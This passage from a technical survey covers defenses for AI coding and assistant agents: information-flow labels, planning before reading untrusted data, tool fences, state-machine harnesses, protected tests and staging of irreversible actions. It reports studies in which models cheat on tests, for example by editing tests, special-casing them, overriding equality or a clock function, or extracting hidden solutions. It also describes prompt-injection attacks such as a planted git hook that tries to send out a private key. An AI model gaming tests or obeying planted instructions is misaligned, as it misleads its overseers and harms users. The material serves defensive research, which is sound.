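Event v6 is an external send with both labels, so the last rule derives Deny(v6), and FORGE blocks the email. Without v4 and v5, the email would be tainted but not secret, and FORGE would allow it. FORGE would also allow it if the vendor's document were trusted, because the email would then be secret but not tainted.

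That second exception makes sense if users sometimes send confidential material to outsiders on purpose. The billing company forbids sending customer data out under any circumstances, and an agent can send it by mistake even without a planted instruction. The company should therefore remove `Tainted(x)` from the last rule.

The rules never examine the email's wording. If v6 said only "Thanks, received", the verdict would be the same.

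FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and its graph includes every relevant dependency. A missing dependency may let a harmful action through, and an extra one may block a harmless action. FORGE covers tool calls and common web libraries but not code that opens a raw network connection, so a sandbox and an outbound proxy have to close that route.

### Results on AgentDojo

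Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. A GPT-4o agent completed five rounds of the benchmark, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs.

FORGE enforced two policies in separate tests. The first forbids any consequential call once the context contains untrusted content, and forbids disclosing confidential content to a destination not cleared for it. This policy came from FIDES, a system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The second, Palumbo and colleagues' own provenance policy, checks where individual arguments came from. In all the results below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defense built into AgentDojo.

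| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Model-chosen list of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's calls. The final column excludes cases in which FORGE blocked all of those calls. In all the attacks that still took effect under the two policies (12 and 10 of 4,745), the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks actions but not the text of the answer. These rates come from a single style of attack, so they don't show how often an attacker who studied the policy would find a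 gap in it.

The FIDES policy more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. It refused at least one action in 287 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of those. The provenance policy refused at least one action in 151 runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of them. A structured refusal can't help the agent much if the policy blocks every way to complete the task.

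This comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because Palumbo and colleagues ran its policy with AgentDojo's standard agent, whereas the full system also hides some tool results from the planning model. It stores them in variables, which the planner can pass to other tools without reading the contents, so the contents stay out of its context. The FIDES paper reports only a "modest loss in utility" on the same benchmark. The 33.2 percent is better read as the result of applying strict rules without hiding tool results.

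### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes the separation further. It fixes the sequence of actions before any model reads untrusted content. Suppose a user at the billing company writes, "Send our standard terms to the billing contact named in the supplier's latest email." The plan might look like this:

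```
mail    = latest_email(from = "supplier")
address = extract("billing contact's address", mail)
send_email(to = address, attach = "terms.pdf")
```

The run then goes as follows:

1. A planning model writes the program from the user's request alone. It has read nothing from the supplier, so text in the email can't add a step to the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records where the value `mail` came from.
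3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the email to a separate model that has no tools. This quarantined model can only return an answer. A planted instruction might make the answer wrong but can't make the model send anything.
4. The answer inherits the email's provenance. Before sending, the interpreter checks the provenance of each argument against a policy. Because the address came from an outsider, the policy might require the user to confirm it.

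The fourth step is necessary because a fixed plan protects the sequence of actions but not the values in them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes a small agent with a quarantined model but no provenance tags. A planted instruction makes that model copy the user's private notes into an answer the plan was already going to send, so the notes leak without any unplanned action. Adding tags stops the leak but also blocks the legitimate reply.

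A plan can also give the quarantined model too much authority. In another of Dongol's examples, a support desk asks the model whether a customer's email contains the right credential, then releases the order details if the answer is yes. An email can cause the model to answer yes without containing the credential. To test this weakness, Dongol replayed recorded answers from an online game in which models guarded accounts with secret codes. One short input had opened 43 of the accounts. Dongol selected those cases, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The weakness can be fixed by having the model extract the credential and ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

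*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. This figure can't be compared directly with FORGE's 62.5 percent, because scores depend on the agent's model and prompts as well as the defense. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, repeating the user's request raised the undefended agent's score from 79.0 to 83.7 percent.

CaMeL's approach works well when the user's request determines the steps of the task. It works less well for the billing agent, because the next step in debugging usually depends on the last test's output. If a developer asks the agent to follow a payment provider's migration guide, the steps are in an untrusted document. The planner must either read the guide, which exposes it to any instructions planted there, or plan without those steps.

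### When everything becomes tainted

An agent that plans as it goes has a different problem, which researchers call over-tainting or label creep. If the billing agent reads a library's public documentation early in a run, a conservative tracker treats everything the model produces afterward as tainted, including a database change that the developer asked for before the agent opened the page. Under the FIDES rule for consequential calls, the agent can do little more than read for the rest of the run.

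In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined whether dividing work among several agents would help. They simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. Each agent kept every label it received and passed them on with its messages. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

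Arrangements with more direct links between agents lost less, because fewer intermediaries picked up labels while relaying messages. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points over an ideal arrangement. Using more agents also helped, as did assigning the sensitive calls to a few of them. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement stopped the labels from spreading.

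The simulation used no language models, and a policy wouldn't block every sensitive call, so the figures don't predict how many real tasks would fail. They do support Gregory and colleagues' conclusion that a usable system also needs a way to remove labels.

### Ways to loosen the labels

A harness can judge each argument separately instead of the whole context. FORGE's provenance policy treats an email address as anchored if it appears in the user's request or in records the operator maintains. If a developer asks the agent to send a summary to a named accountant, the agent can read an untrusted page first and still send the email, but an instruction planted in the page can't add another recipient.

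The policy also requires that the user asked for the kind of effect, such as a deletion, and that the specific target is authorized. The target's authorization is hard to check when the request describes the target indirectly. For "delete the largest file", FORGE recomputes which file is largest from the listing the agent received and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, so another rule denies the call if any listing in the context points to a different file.

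This precision requires someone to foresee each such case. In three attacked runs without the repeated request, the agent booked an expensive hotel that the attacker wanted. The hotel was in a trusted catalog and the dates matched the user's, but no rule covered the user's price limit. The published email rules also authorize the recipient but not the body, so a planted instruction might still get customer data into a message to an approved address. The billing company would have to keep the stricter rule on secrets alongside these rules.

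Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced an action and drop the labels of the rest, which reduces refusals. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9 percent of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test, but because the method can miss influences, a constraint that relies on it is no longer enforced for every possible output.

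*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which is also meant to track influence through the model. In 140 test scenarios where untrusted data didn't affect the action, NeuroTaint raised one false alarm and FIDES raised 94. In 40 scenarios where the data affected the agent's decisions indirectly, NeuroTaint caught 37 and FIDES caught 17. However, in 14 scenarios where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and FIDES in nine. NeuroTaint's developers designed the benchmark, so independent tests could give different results.

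A person can also review data and remove its label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to work that combines such approvals with planning that avoids tainted data where possible, so the agent needs fewer approvals. The environment still enforces the constraint, but the reviewer becomes a trusted component, like the person who approves database changes.

### What correct tracking can't fix

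Tracking relies on the labels that data has when it enters the system. Like Wu and Gong's checker, even a perfect tracker can't protect a file that no record marks as secret.

A trusted label also doesn't make a value correct. Arunkumar and colleagues study agents that schedule maintenance for industrial machines. An agent might wrongly conclude from a legitimate sensor reading that a healthy machine has three cycles left before it fails. A provenance check would find nothing wrong, although acting on the estimate would be expensive. Similarly, the billing agent could apply the wrong tax rate from a trusted configuration file.

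Chinaei points out that a refusal can carry information, because an agent may learn from it that a protected item exists and reveal this in a later permitted action.

### Locking before the first untrusted read

The bluntest way to stop planted instructions is a fence, which takes tools away from the agent around the time it reads untrusted content. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November, shows that the timing decides whether a fence works. In three versions of a small agent, the plan reads an email, reads a secret, and locks the tool for sending messages:

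| Version | Order | What a planted instruction could send out |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret and anything already in the agent's memory |
| Middle fence | Email, lock, secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Early fence | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

The middle version is unsafe even though the agent locks the tool before it reads the secret. A model can act on a planted instruction at any point after reading it, and the agent may already hold private data from earlier work, so the gap closes only if the tool is locked before the agent reads the email.

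Dongol's theorem applies when the monitor permanently revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. Any leak that then occurs would also occur if the same plan ran with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The machine-checked proof holds for every plan in the formal model, however persuasive the planted instruction is.

The theorem does assume that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, that each planted instruction triggers only a single call, and that the points at which the model obeys such instructions don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. It also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of outgoing messages but not their timing. The theorem doesn't cover a coding agent that chooses each step as it goes, although the reason for locking early still applies to such an agent.

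A fence also blocks legitimate calls, and the theorem doesn't count this as a failure because the comparison agent works under the same fence. In Dongol's later analysis of an AgentDojo banking task, a fence on payments stops the agent from paying an attacker who planted an instruction in a bill, but also stops it from paying the bill. A list of approved payees would let the agent pay the bill and block payments to anyone not on the list, but it wouldn't block a second payment to a biller who is.

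An operator can return the tools safely by starting a fresh session, since the new context doesn't contain the planted text. If the operator returns them while the old text is still in the context, that text could again influence how the agent uses them. The billing agent could read outside documentation in one session, without access to the database, email or the code host, and edit code in another. If the first session leaves notes for the second, the harness has to treat those notes as untrusted too, because they could contain the planted text.

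## Fixing the order of work and checking the result

Giving the billing agent one session for reading outside documents and another for editing code sets a small part of the order in which it works. A gate that requires approval before a production write still lets the model choose among all its other calls. In a state-machine harness, the software sets the whole order by deciding which step comes next, and the model only fills in the details.

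### One permitted step at a time

Suppose the billing company wants a monthly report of unpaid invoices. The harness could divide the job into four named states:

| State | Only permitted tool | Check on the output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | `read_invoices` | Every invoice has a number, a date and an amount | Validate |
| Validate | `mark_invalid` | Every invoice has the mark "valid" or "invalid" | Calculate |
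| Calculate | `sum_unpaid` | One total per customer | Report |
| Report | `write_report` | The file has all the required headings | Done |

In each state, the harness works as follows:

1. It offers the model only that state's tool and requires a call.
2. It runs the tool and compares the result with a schema, a description of the fields and types the result must have.
3. If the result fits, the harness moves to the next state. If not, it returns the error to the model and allows another attempt.
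4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it halts the run and alerts a person.

The order of work passes the adversary test because the harness has no route from Load to Report, so no output can skip validation. An adversary could still mark every invoice valid, and the schema would accept this because it describes only the form of the answer. Halting is safe in this job because nothing takes effect before the last step.

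### Dhage's test of repeatability

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested a harness of this kind on two synthetic tasks. In one, the agent calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. In the other, it classified the ten clauses of a contract by keyword. Each task had four steps in a fixed order and a single correct answer. Two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, performed each task 100 times under each condition.

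The main measure was the reproducibility rate, the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common one, so a single different word breaks the match.

| Task | Model | No harness | First harness | Harness with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

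According to Dhage's statistical tests, the first harness significantly raised reproducibility in one of the four cells and significantly lowered it in two. These changes are less certain than the paper suggests, because a standard comparison of proportions gives *p* of about 0.07 for the improvement and about 0.08 and 0.01 for the declines.

Dhage checked the records to find out why a harness would make runs less alike. The tools, states and final answers were nearly identical from run to run. But each model also wrote a plan before starting, and the harness recorded the plan without constraining its wording. If a step appeared as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another, the two counted as different.

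The second version of the harness required the plan to be a structured list of states and tools. It rejected any plan that didn't fit the state machine, and halted the run if two further attempts also failed. It recorded the approved list instead of the model's own words. Each task allowed only one sequence of states and tools, so all accepted plans for a task produced the same entry in the record. Much of the gain therefore comes from how the harness keeps its records. The agents' behavior had less room to improve, since they already completed at least 97 percent of runs correctly.

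The rate is 1.000 in all four cells according to the paper's abstract, but 0.980 for Qwen on the loans in its results table. In two of those runs the model never called the required tool, even after retries.

Compared with no harness, the checked plan cut token use by 15 to 17 percent. With the plan, Qwen finished 14 to 25 percent faster, while Gemma took 41 to 47 percent longer. Dhage suspects that Gemma needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan, but didn't count them.

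The study measures repeatability, not safety, so an agent that deleted the same table in all 100 runs would score 1.00. Repeatability still makes audits easier, because a run that differs from the usual record stands out.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

The steps for fixing a bug can't all be named in advance, so a harness can instead require the agent to see certain evidence before it acts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECLoop, a system that does this. Before the run, a model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists the evidence required for each kind of change. For example, before editing the function that calculates tax, the billing agent might have to open every function that calls it.

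ECLoop drops any condition that it can't tie to specific code. During the run, ordinary software checks the remaining conditions against the recorded commands and their outputs, so the model can't satisfy a condition by claiming to have read a file. The agent can read and search freely, but ECLoop holds back an edit or a final submission until the record contains the relevant evidence.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two models and two harnesses. The share of tasks solved rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, and token use fell slightly. On a sample of 100 tasks, the full system solved 68, while a version that told the agent what was missing but never held back an action solved 58.

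However, ECLoop holds an action on the same target at most three times. It then lets the action through and records which evidence was missing. An adversary could get the edit through by proposing it a fourth time, so the constraint is not enforced. The limit is reasonable for ECLoop's purpose, because a model writes the conditions, and without the limit a mistaken condition could block a good fix indefinitely. Such a limit would be a poor design for the rule on production approvals.

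### Turning repository rules into checks

Many projects keep rules for agents in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the model's context. Programs can check some of these rules. A linter can find forbidden patterns within a file. A structural test checks how files depend on one another and could, for example, fail if the invoice code imports anything from the payments code.

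Such a check enforces a rule only if a failure blocks something. Development teams usually arrange this with a merge gate, a setting on the code host that blocks changes to the main branch until certain checks pass. The agent can still write anything on its own branch, but code that fails won't reach anyone else through the main branch. The gate has to take its checks from a copy that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, the agent could switch off a check in the same change it is supposed to test.

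Enforced conventions may also help reviewers. In an experiment from *Steerability via constraints*, a small model searched a codebase for 11 planted backdoors. It found 6 in unconstrained code and 10 when tools enforced strict conventions, though 11 backdoors is a small sample.

Writing checks by hand takes time, so Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, had models generate them from instruction files. The system keeps each rule together with the headings above it, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. One model rewrites the rule as a complete statement and sorts it into a category, and another produces the check:

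| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | A wrapper inspects the command before it runs |
| Code patterns | Prefer arrow functions | A program searches the parsed code |
| Structure | This folder may contain only four named subfolders | A program examines file locations and imports |
| Design intent | Don't use another component's storage keys | A model judges the change and can only warn |

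ContextCov produced 788 checks from the instruction files of 12 Python projects, and 93 of them were of the last kind. The checks reported 5,435 violations in the existing code. People reviewed a random sample of 384 and agreed with 82.8 percent, so about one report in six was a false alarm. Sharma doesn't report how many enforceable rules ContextCov missed. The instruction files were probably clearer than most, because a model had written them from the projects' documentation and settings.

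Sharma then gave an agent 300 bug-fixing tasks. With ContextCov's feedback, 88.3 percent of its final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0 percent when the agent had only the instruction file in its context. ContextCov's own checks decided what counted as a violation, so the comparison is weak evidence about compliance with rules that ContextCov misread or missed. The agent also solved 172 tasks with the checks and 159 without them, which is stronger evidence. That difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.031), before any correction for the study's three comparisons.

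A third group of runs used a second model to review each patch, and Sharma reports that only 50.3 percent of those patches complied. But the paper lists the same counts for these runs under ContextCov's checks and under the reviewing model's judgments, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

ContextCov's command checks are easy to get around. ContextCov puts its `npm` wrapper ahead of the real program in the shell's search path, so a script that calls the real program by its full path skips the wrapper. Sharma says ContextCov is meant to keep a well-intentioned agent from degrading a project, not to serve as a security sandbox.

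### Checks that a model learns to write

ContextCov works only if someone has already written down the rules. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) had a model work out the rules from its mistakes in text versions of games such as chess and Sudoku. Models often lose these games by breaking the rules. In one chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78 percent of losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

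The same model wrote the code to prevent them:

1. The model writes two functions. `propose_action` suggests a move, and `is_legal_action` judges whether a given move is legal.
2. The harness plays the game with this code and stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
3. The model receives up to five of these failures, with error messages, and revises the code. If `is_legal_action` had approved the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it had correctly rejected the move, the model revises only `propose_action`.
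4. A search algorithm keeps several versions of the code and chooses which to revise next. It stops when the code makes no illegal moves or time runs out.

In actual play, the model chooses each move itself. If `is_legal_action` rejects the move, the harness asks the model again and adds a warning.

Training took an average of 14.5 rounds of revision. Lou and colleagues then tested the code on new rollouts of all 145 games and found no illegal moves. They state in the abstract that the harness prevents all illegal moves, but they report in an appendix that only 96.6 to 99.9 percent of moves were legal during actual play in seven of the 16 one-player games examined. The test rollouts may have used moves from `propose_action`, whereas in play the model chose the moves and could reach positions where `is_legal_action` was wrong.

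The harness still raised the share of legal moves in a peg-jumping puzzle from 68 to 98 percent. With the harness, Flash won 56 percent of two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38 percent. In another version, the generated code chose every move without the model. All its moves were legal in the 16 one-player games, and it earned a higher average reward (0.870) than Flash with the harness (0.745).

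A check learned this way is only an estimate of the real rule. In these experiments, the rule was built into the game, which reported each violation, and violations did no harm. The billing company could let an agent make thousands of forbidden changes to a disposable test database, but not to the production one. The company would also need to already have a way to detect forbidden changes, which it could use directly as the gate.

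### Deciding when the work is finished

To enforce "pass the tests", the harness has to run them itself instead of accepting the agent's report, as noted earlier. For the billing agent, this could work as follows:

1. The agent submits its change, and the harness takes only the files that the agent may edit.
2. The harness applies them to a clean copy of the repository. The tests and their settings come from a version that the agent can't change.
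3. A fresh container, without credentials or network access, runs the tests.
4. A program outside the container records the result together with an identifier for that exact version of the code. The merge gate reads this record and nothing else.

The clean copy removes the effect of edited tests and of settings that skip tests. The identifier prevents the agent from passing the tests with one version and merging another.

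The agent's code can still interfere with the tests as they run, because tests usually load the code they check and run in the same process. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a case in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the clock function that a scoring program relied on. It is safer to run the agent's code as a separate program with fewer privileges and give the tests only the plain text or numbers it returns, so that it can't alter how the tests check its answers.

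### How much protecting the tests helps

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models cheat when they can't pass tests honestly. They changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the description implies 2. They instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A solution that follows the description always fails such a test, so an agent that passes must have cheated.

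One set had 349 tasks from real software projects, and another had 103 shorter problems. Each task had two versions, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two tests that contradicted each other. When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it cheated on 76 percent of the project tasks with a wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from passing by editing them. It did not stop the other methods that Zhong and colleagues found:

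- code that recognizes a particular test and returns the answer it expects;
- code that counts how often a test has called it and changes its answer accordingly;
- a returned object that claims to equal whatever a test compares it with.

Read-only access therefore helps more with some models than with others. On the contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14 percent of their cheats. Running the agent's code as a separate program would block the returned-object method, and restarting that program for each call would block the call-counting method. Neither would stop the agent from reading a test and writing code that recognizes it.

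Softer measures worked well for some models. When agents could end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory project tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on the shorter problems from 92 to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated on 33 percent. These rates don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

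Newer models still look for shortcuts. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the length of task the model can complete ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The model had also extracted hidden solutions. A hidden test gives no protection if the agent can find it, so the billing company should keep these tests outside the sandbox.

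The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it checked cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, The Decoder reports. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a judging model found cheating in 51 percent of GPT-5.4's runs and 71 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Moving both models to a shared harness made no significant difference. The score the agent could see exceeded the score on held-out data by a wider margin in runs with cheating, so a large gap is a useful warning sign.

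These rates can't be compared with one another or with *ImpossibleBench*, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. None of the newer evaluations repeats the comparison between hidden and read-only tests. A newer model still can't edit a file that the environment protects, but a more capable one may find more ways to pass the tests without doing the task.

### Which parts of the harness a model may change

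A model can be allowed to change part of its harness. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent studies records of its failures, proposes small changes to its harness, and keeps a change only if it passes regression tests, which check that earlier abilities still work. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, including on tasks held out from the process. But this depends on the agent having no control over the tests. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns that a system that can rewrite its own tests may learn to pass them without improving.

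Ornith-1.0, a family of open-weight coding models that DeepReinforce released in June (Willison, 2026, *Ornith-1.0*), makes the division explicit. During training, the model writes a scaffold for each task (the instructions and procedure that will guide its work), then uses it to solve the task. It receives reward for both steps, so it would also learn to tamper with the scoring if that were possible and increased its reward.

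DeepReinforce therefore separates two layers, according to Spence, a developer who borrowed the idea for a personal coding harness. The outer layer is fixed and contains the environment, the tools, the isolated verification of results, and controls against tampering. The inner layer is the scaffold, which the model may rewrite. DeepReinforce also adds a rule-based monitor and a judging model that doesn't change during training. Because the judge is also a model, it only supplements the boundary.

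The outer layer holds the trusted components, and a model can safely rewrite anything that no enforced constraint depends on. The billing agent could choose its own plan, notes, helper scripts and order of debugging, but it must not be able to change the tests, the program that runs them, the merge gate, or the list of files it may edit.

### "Pass the tests without editing them"

The company can make its existing tests read-only in the sandbox, using the write protection described earlier, and let the agent run them without limit. It should keep a second set of tests outside the sandbox for the final check. This avoids most of the drawbacks of hiding every test, because the agent still has some to work from. Code that special-cases the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones.

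The harness needs to limit feedback from the hidden tests, because an error message such as "expected 48.20" reveals an answer that the agent can copy into its code. If the harness returns only pass or fail for the whole set and allows ten submissions, the agent learns at most ten bits of information about the tests.

Sometimes a test is wrong, or a new feature changes what the code should do. The agent needs a way to report this and stop, so that a person can edit the test. If the company wants the agent to write new tests, a person should approve them in a separate change before they count.

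These pieces let the company enforce the rule "no change reaches the main branch unless the protected tests pass on it". Code that passes can still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover, such as refunds in a foreign currency.

### "Keep the code readable"

The company can check readability only through proxies, such as a limit of 40 lines per function, a minimum number of comments, or a ban on one-letter names. A merge gate can enforce each of these.

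Suppose the gate rejects a 120-line function that the agent has written. The agent could find the separate ideas in the function and give each its own well-named function. It could also cut the code every 40 lines, call the pieces `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3`, and pass a dozen variables from each to the next. Both versions pass, but the second is harder to read than the original. The agent may choose the second without intending to deceive, because it is the quickest way to clear the error.

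The line limit seemed a good measure because short functions tended to be clearer in code that people wrote without a limit in mind. That connection weakens when an agent revises its code until the check passes. Adding more proxies makes it harder to pass without writing clearer code, but it doesn't remove the problem, and it produces more false alarms on good code.

ContextCov's approach to design intent is sensible here because it issues a warning when a judgment is doubtful and leaves the decision to a person. The billing company should enforce the line limit without treating it as a test of readability, leave "keep the code readable" in the prompt, and have the merge gate require a developer's approval. The developer should read the code itself, because an agent can pass every automatic check and still write code that the next person can't follow.

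## Holding back actions that cannot be undone

An environment should put tighter controls on actions that are harder to reverse. When a developer rejects the billing agent's code at the merge gate, nothing outside the agent's branch has changed. Many other actions take effect immediately. Lemkin could recover the database that Replit's agent deleted, but a rollback can't remove an email from a customer's inbox.

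### Sorting effects by reversibility

| Effect | Main control | What a later correction can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to local files | Take a snapshot first and restore it if needed | Little, if no other program has used the files |
| Changes to shared state, such as a database | Stage the change until a commit | Decisions that other people made using the wrong data |
| Messages and payments to outsiders | Delay or approval before release | The recipient has read the message or spent the money |

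A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment. Restoring one works well for the agent's own files, but restoring a shared database would also erase any work other people have done since. Staging avoids this by applying the change to a separate copy first. The harness can discard the change until a commit makes it permanent.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The reservations go through immediately because the agent can cancel them later, although the hotel may charge a fee. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test of held emails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones.

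That result depends on someone having classed email as irreversible. If the integration wrongly listed it as reversible, Atomix would send the message immediately. Atomix also gives each action an identifier so that it can recognize a repeat. Without one, retrying a payment request after its reply was lost could pay twice.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved some permanent loss. People probably report serious losses more often than trivial ones, so the share among all mistakes is likely lower. The paper also introduces YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes and shows the agent what each command did. With YoloFS, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the damage stayed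 staged, so the user could still reject it.

### Running a command before approving it

Staging also lets an approver judge a command by its effects, as Tether does, instead of by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes only old build files in one project but the source code in another, because each project's settings determine what "clean" deletes.

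The Caper system takes a snapshot, runs the command without network access, and gives a model a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. Inside Claude Code, replacing the auto mode classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. On a broader benchmark, the share fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent, and it was 6.7 percent when Caper ran in its own harness. The report of effects also reduced false alarms, cutting the share of matching harmless tasks that Caper's approver blocked from 61.8 to 1 percent.

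The approver is still a model and can misread the report. Wu and colleagues also didn't test Caper against attackers who knew about it. Such an attacker might, for example, split a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands.

### Kairos, step by step

Caper decides after each command, but the purpose of an action may become clear only several steps later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can wait before deciding. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and its project files and network traffic pass through Kairos on the host.

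In the paper's main example, an untrusted guide tells the agent to install a git hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Many projects use such hooks legitimately, but this one is malicious.

1. The agent tries to write the hook. Kairos checks whether a rule forbids the write, whether the values that steer it come from a trusted source, and whether its data may go to that destination. No rule forbids the write, but its source is untrusted, so Kairos defers the decision.
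2. Kairos stages the write in a layer that only the agent can see, and the agent continues. It treats deletions the same way.
3. The agent saves its work, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and the policy refuses the request.
4. Before the hook can reach the real project folder, Kairos asks a decision-maker about it. This is a separate language model by default, but it can be a person. It receives the user's task, the policy, the held action, the origin of its values, and the steps so far, including the attempted theft.
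5. The decision-maker refuses the hook. Kairos discards it and tells the agent. If the decision-maker had approved, Kairos would have merged the hook into the real folder.

When Kairos defers a network request that would change something on another server, it holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. When the agent fetches a page, it needs the real contents to continue, so Kairos decides whether to allow the request before sending it. The decision-maker can release only what the policy deferred and can't override a refusal.

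A check at commit can use all the evidence available when the agent proposed the action, plus everything that happened afterward. A gate that must allow or refuse an action immediately either blocks legitimate hooks or lets this one in. Hempel and colleagues measured the effect of blocking by having Kairos refuse everything it would normally defer. The agent then completed 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark instead of 85.1 percent, with no measurable gain in security.

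Waiting helps only while the environment still holds the action. Once an email has been sent, it can't be recalled, even if later evidence shows that sending it was a mistake. *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system for agents, therefore permits a commit only while outside effects are still staged. Once those effects have been released, the operator can only investigate and compensate, for example with a refund.

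| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo (attacks adapt to the defense) | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The differences in ordinary tasks are small, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. But on AgentDyn under attack, Kairos reduced task completion from 55.5 to 37.1 percent because later steps often needed an action that it was holding. Kairos also doesn't roll back the agent's context, so the context may still contain a stand-in reply to a request that Kairos never sent.

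Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the decision-maker raised token use by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack.

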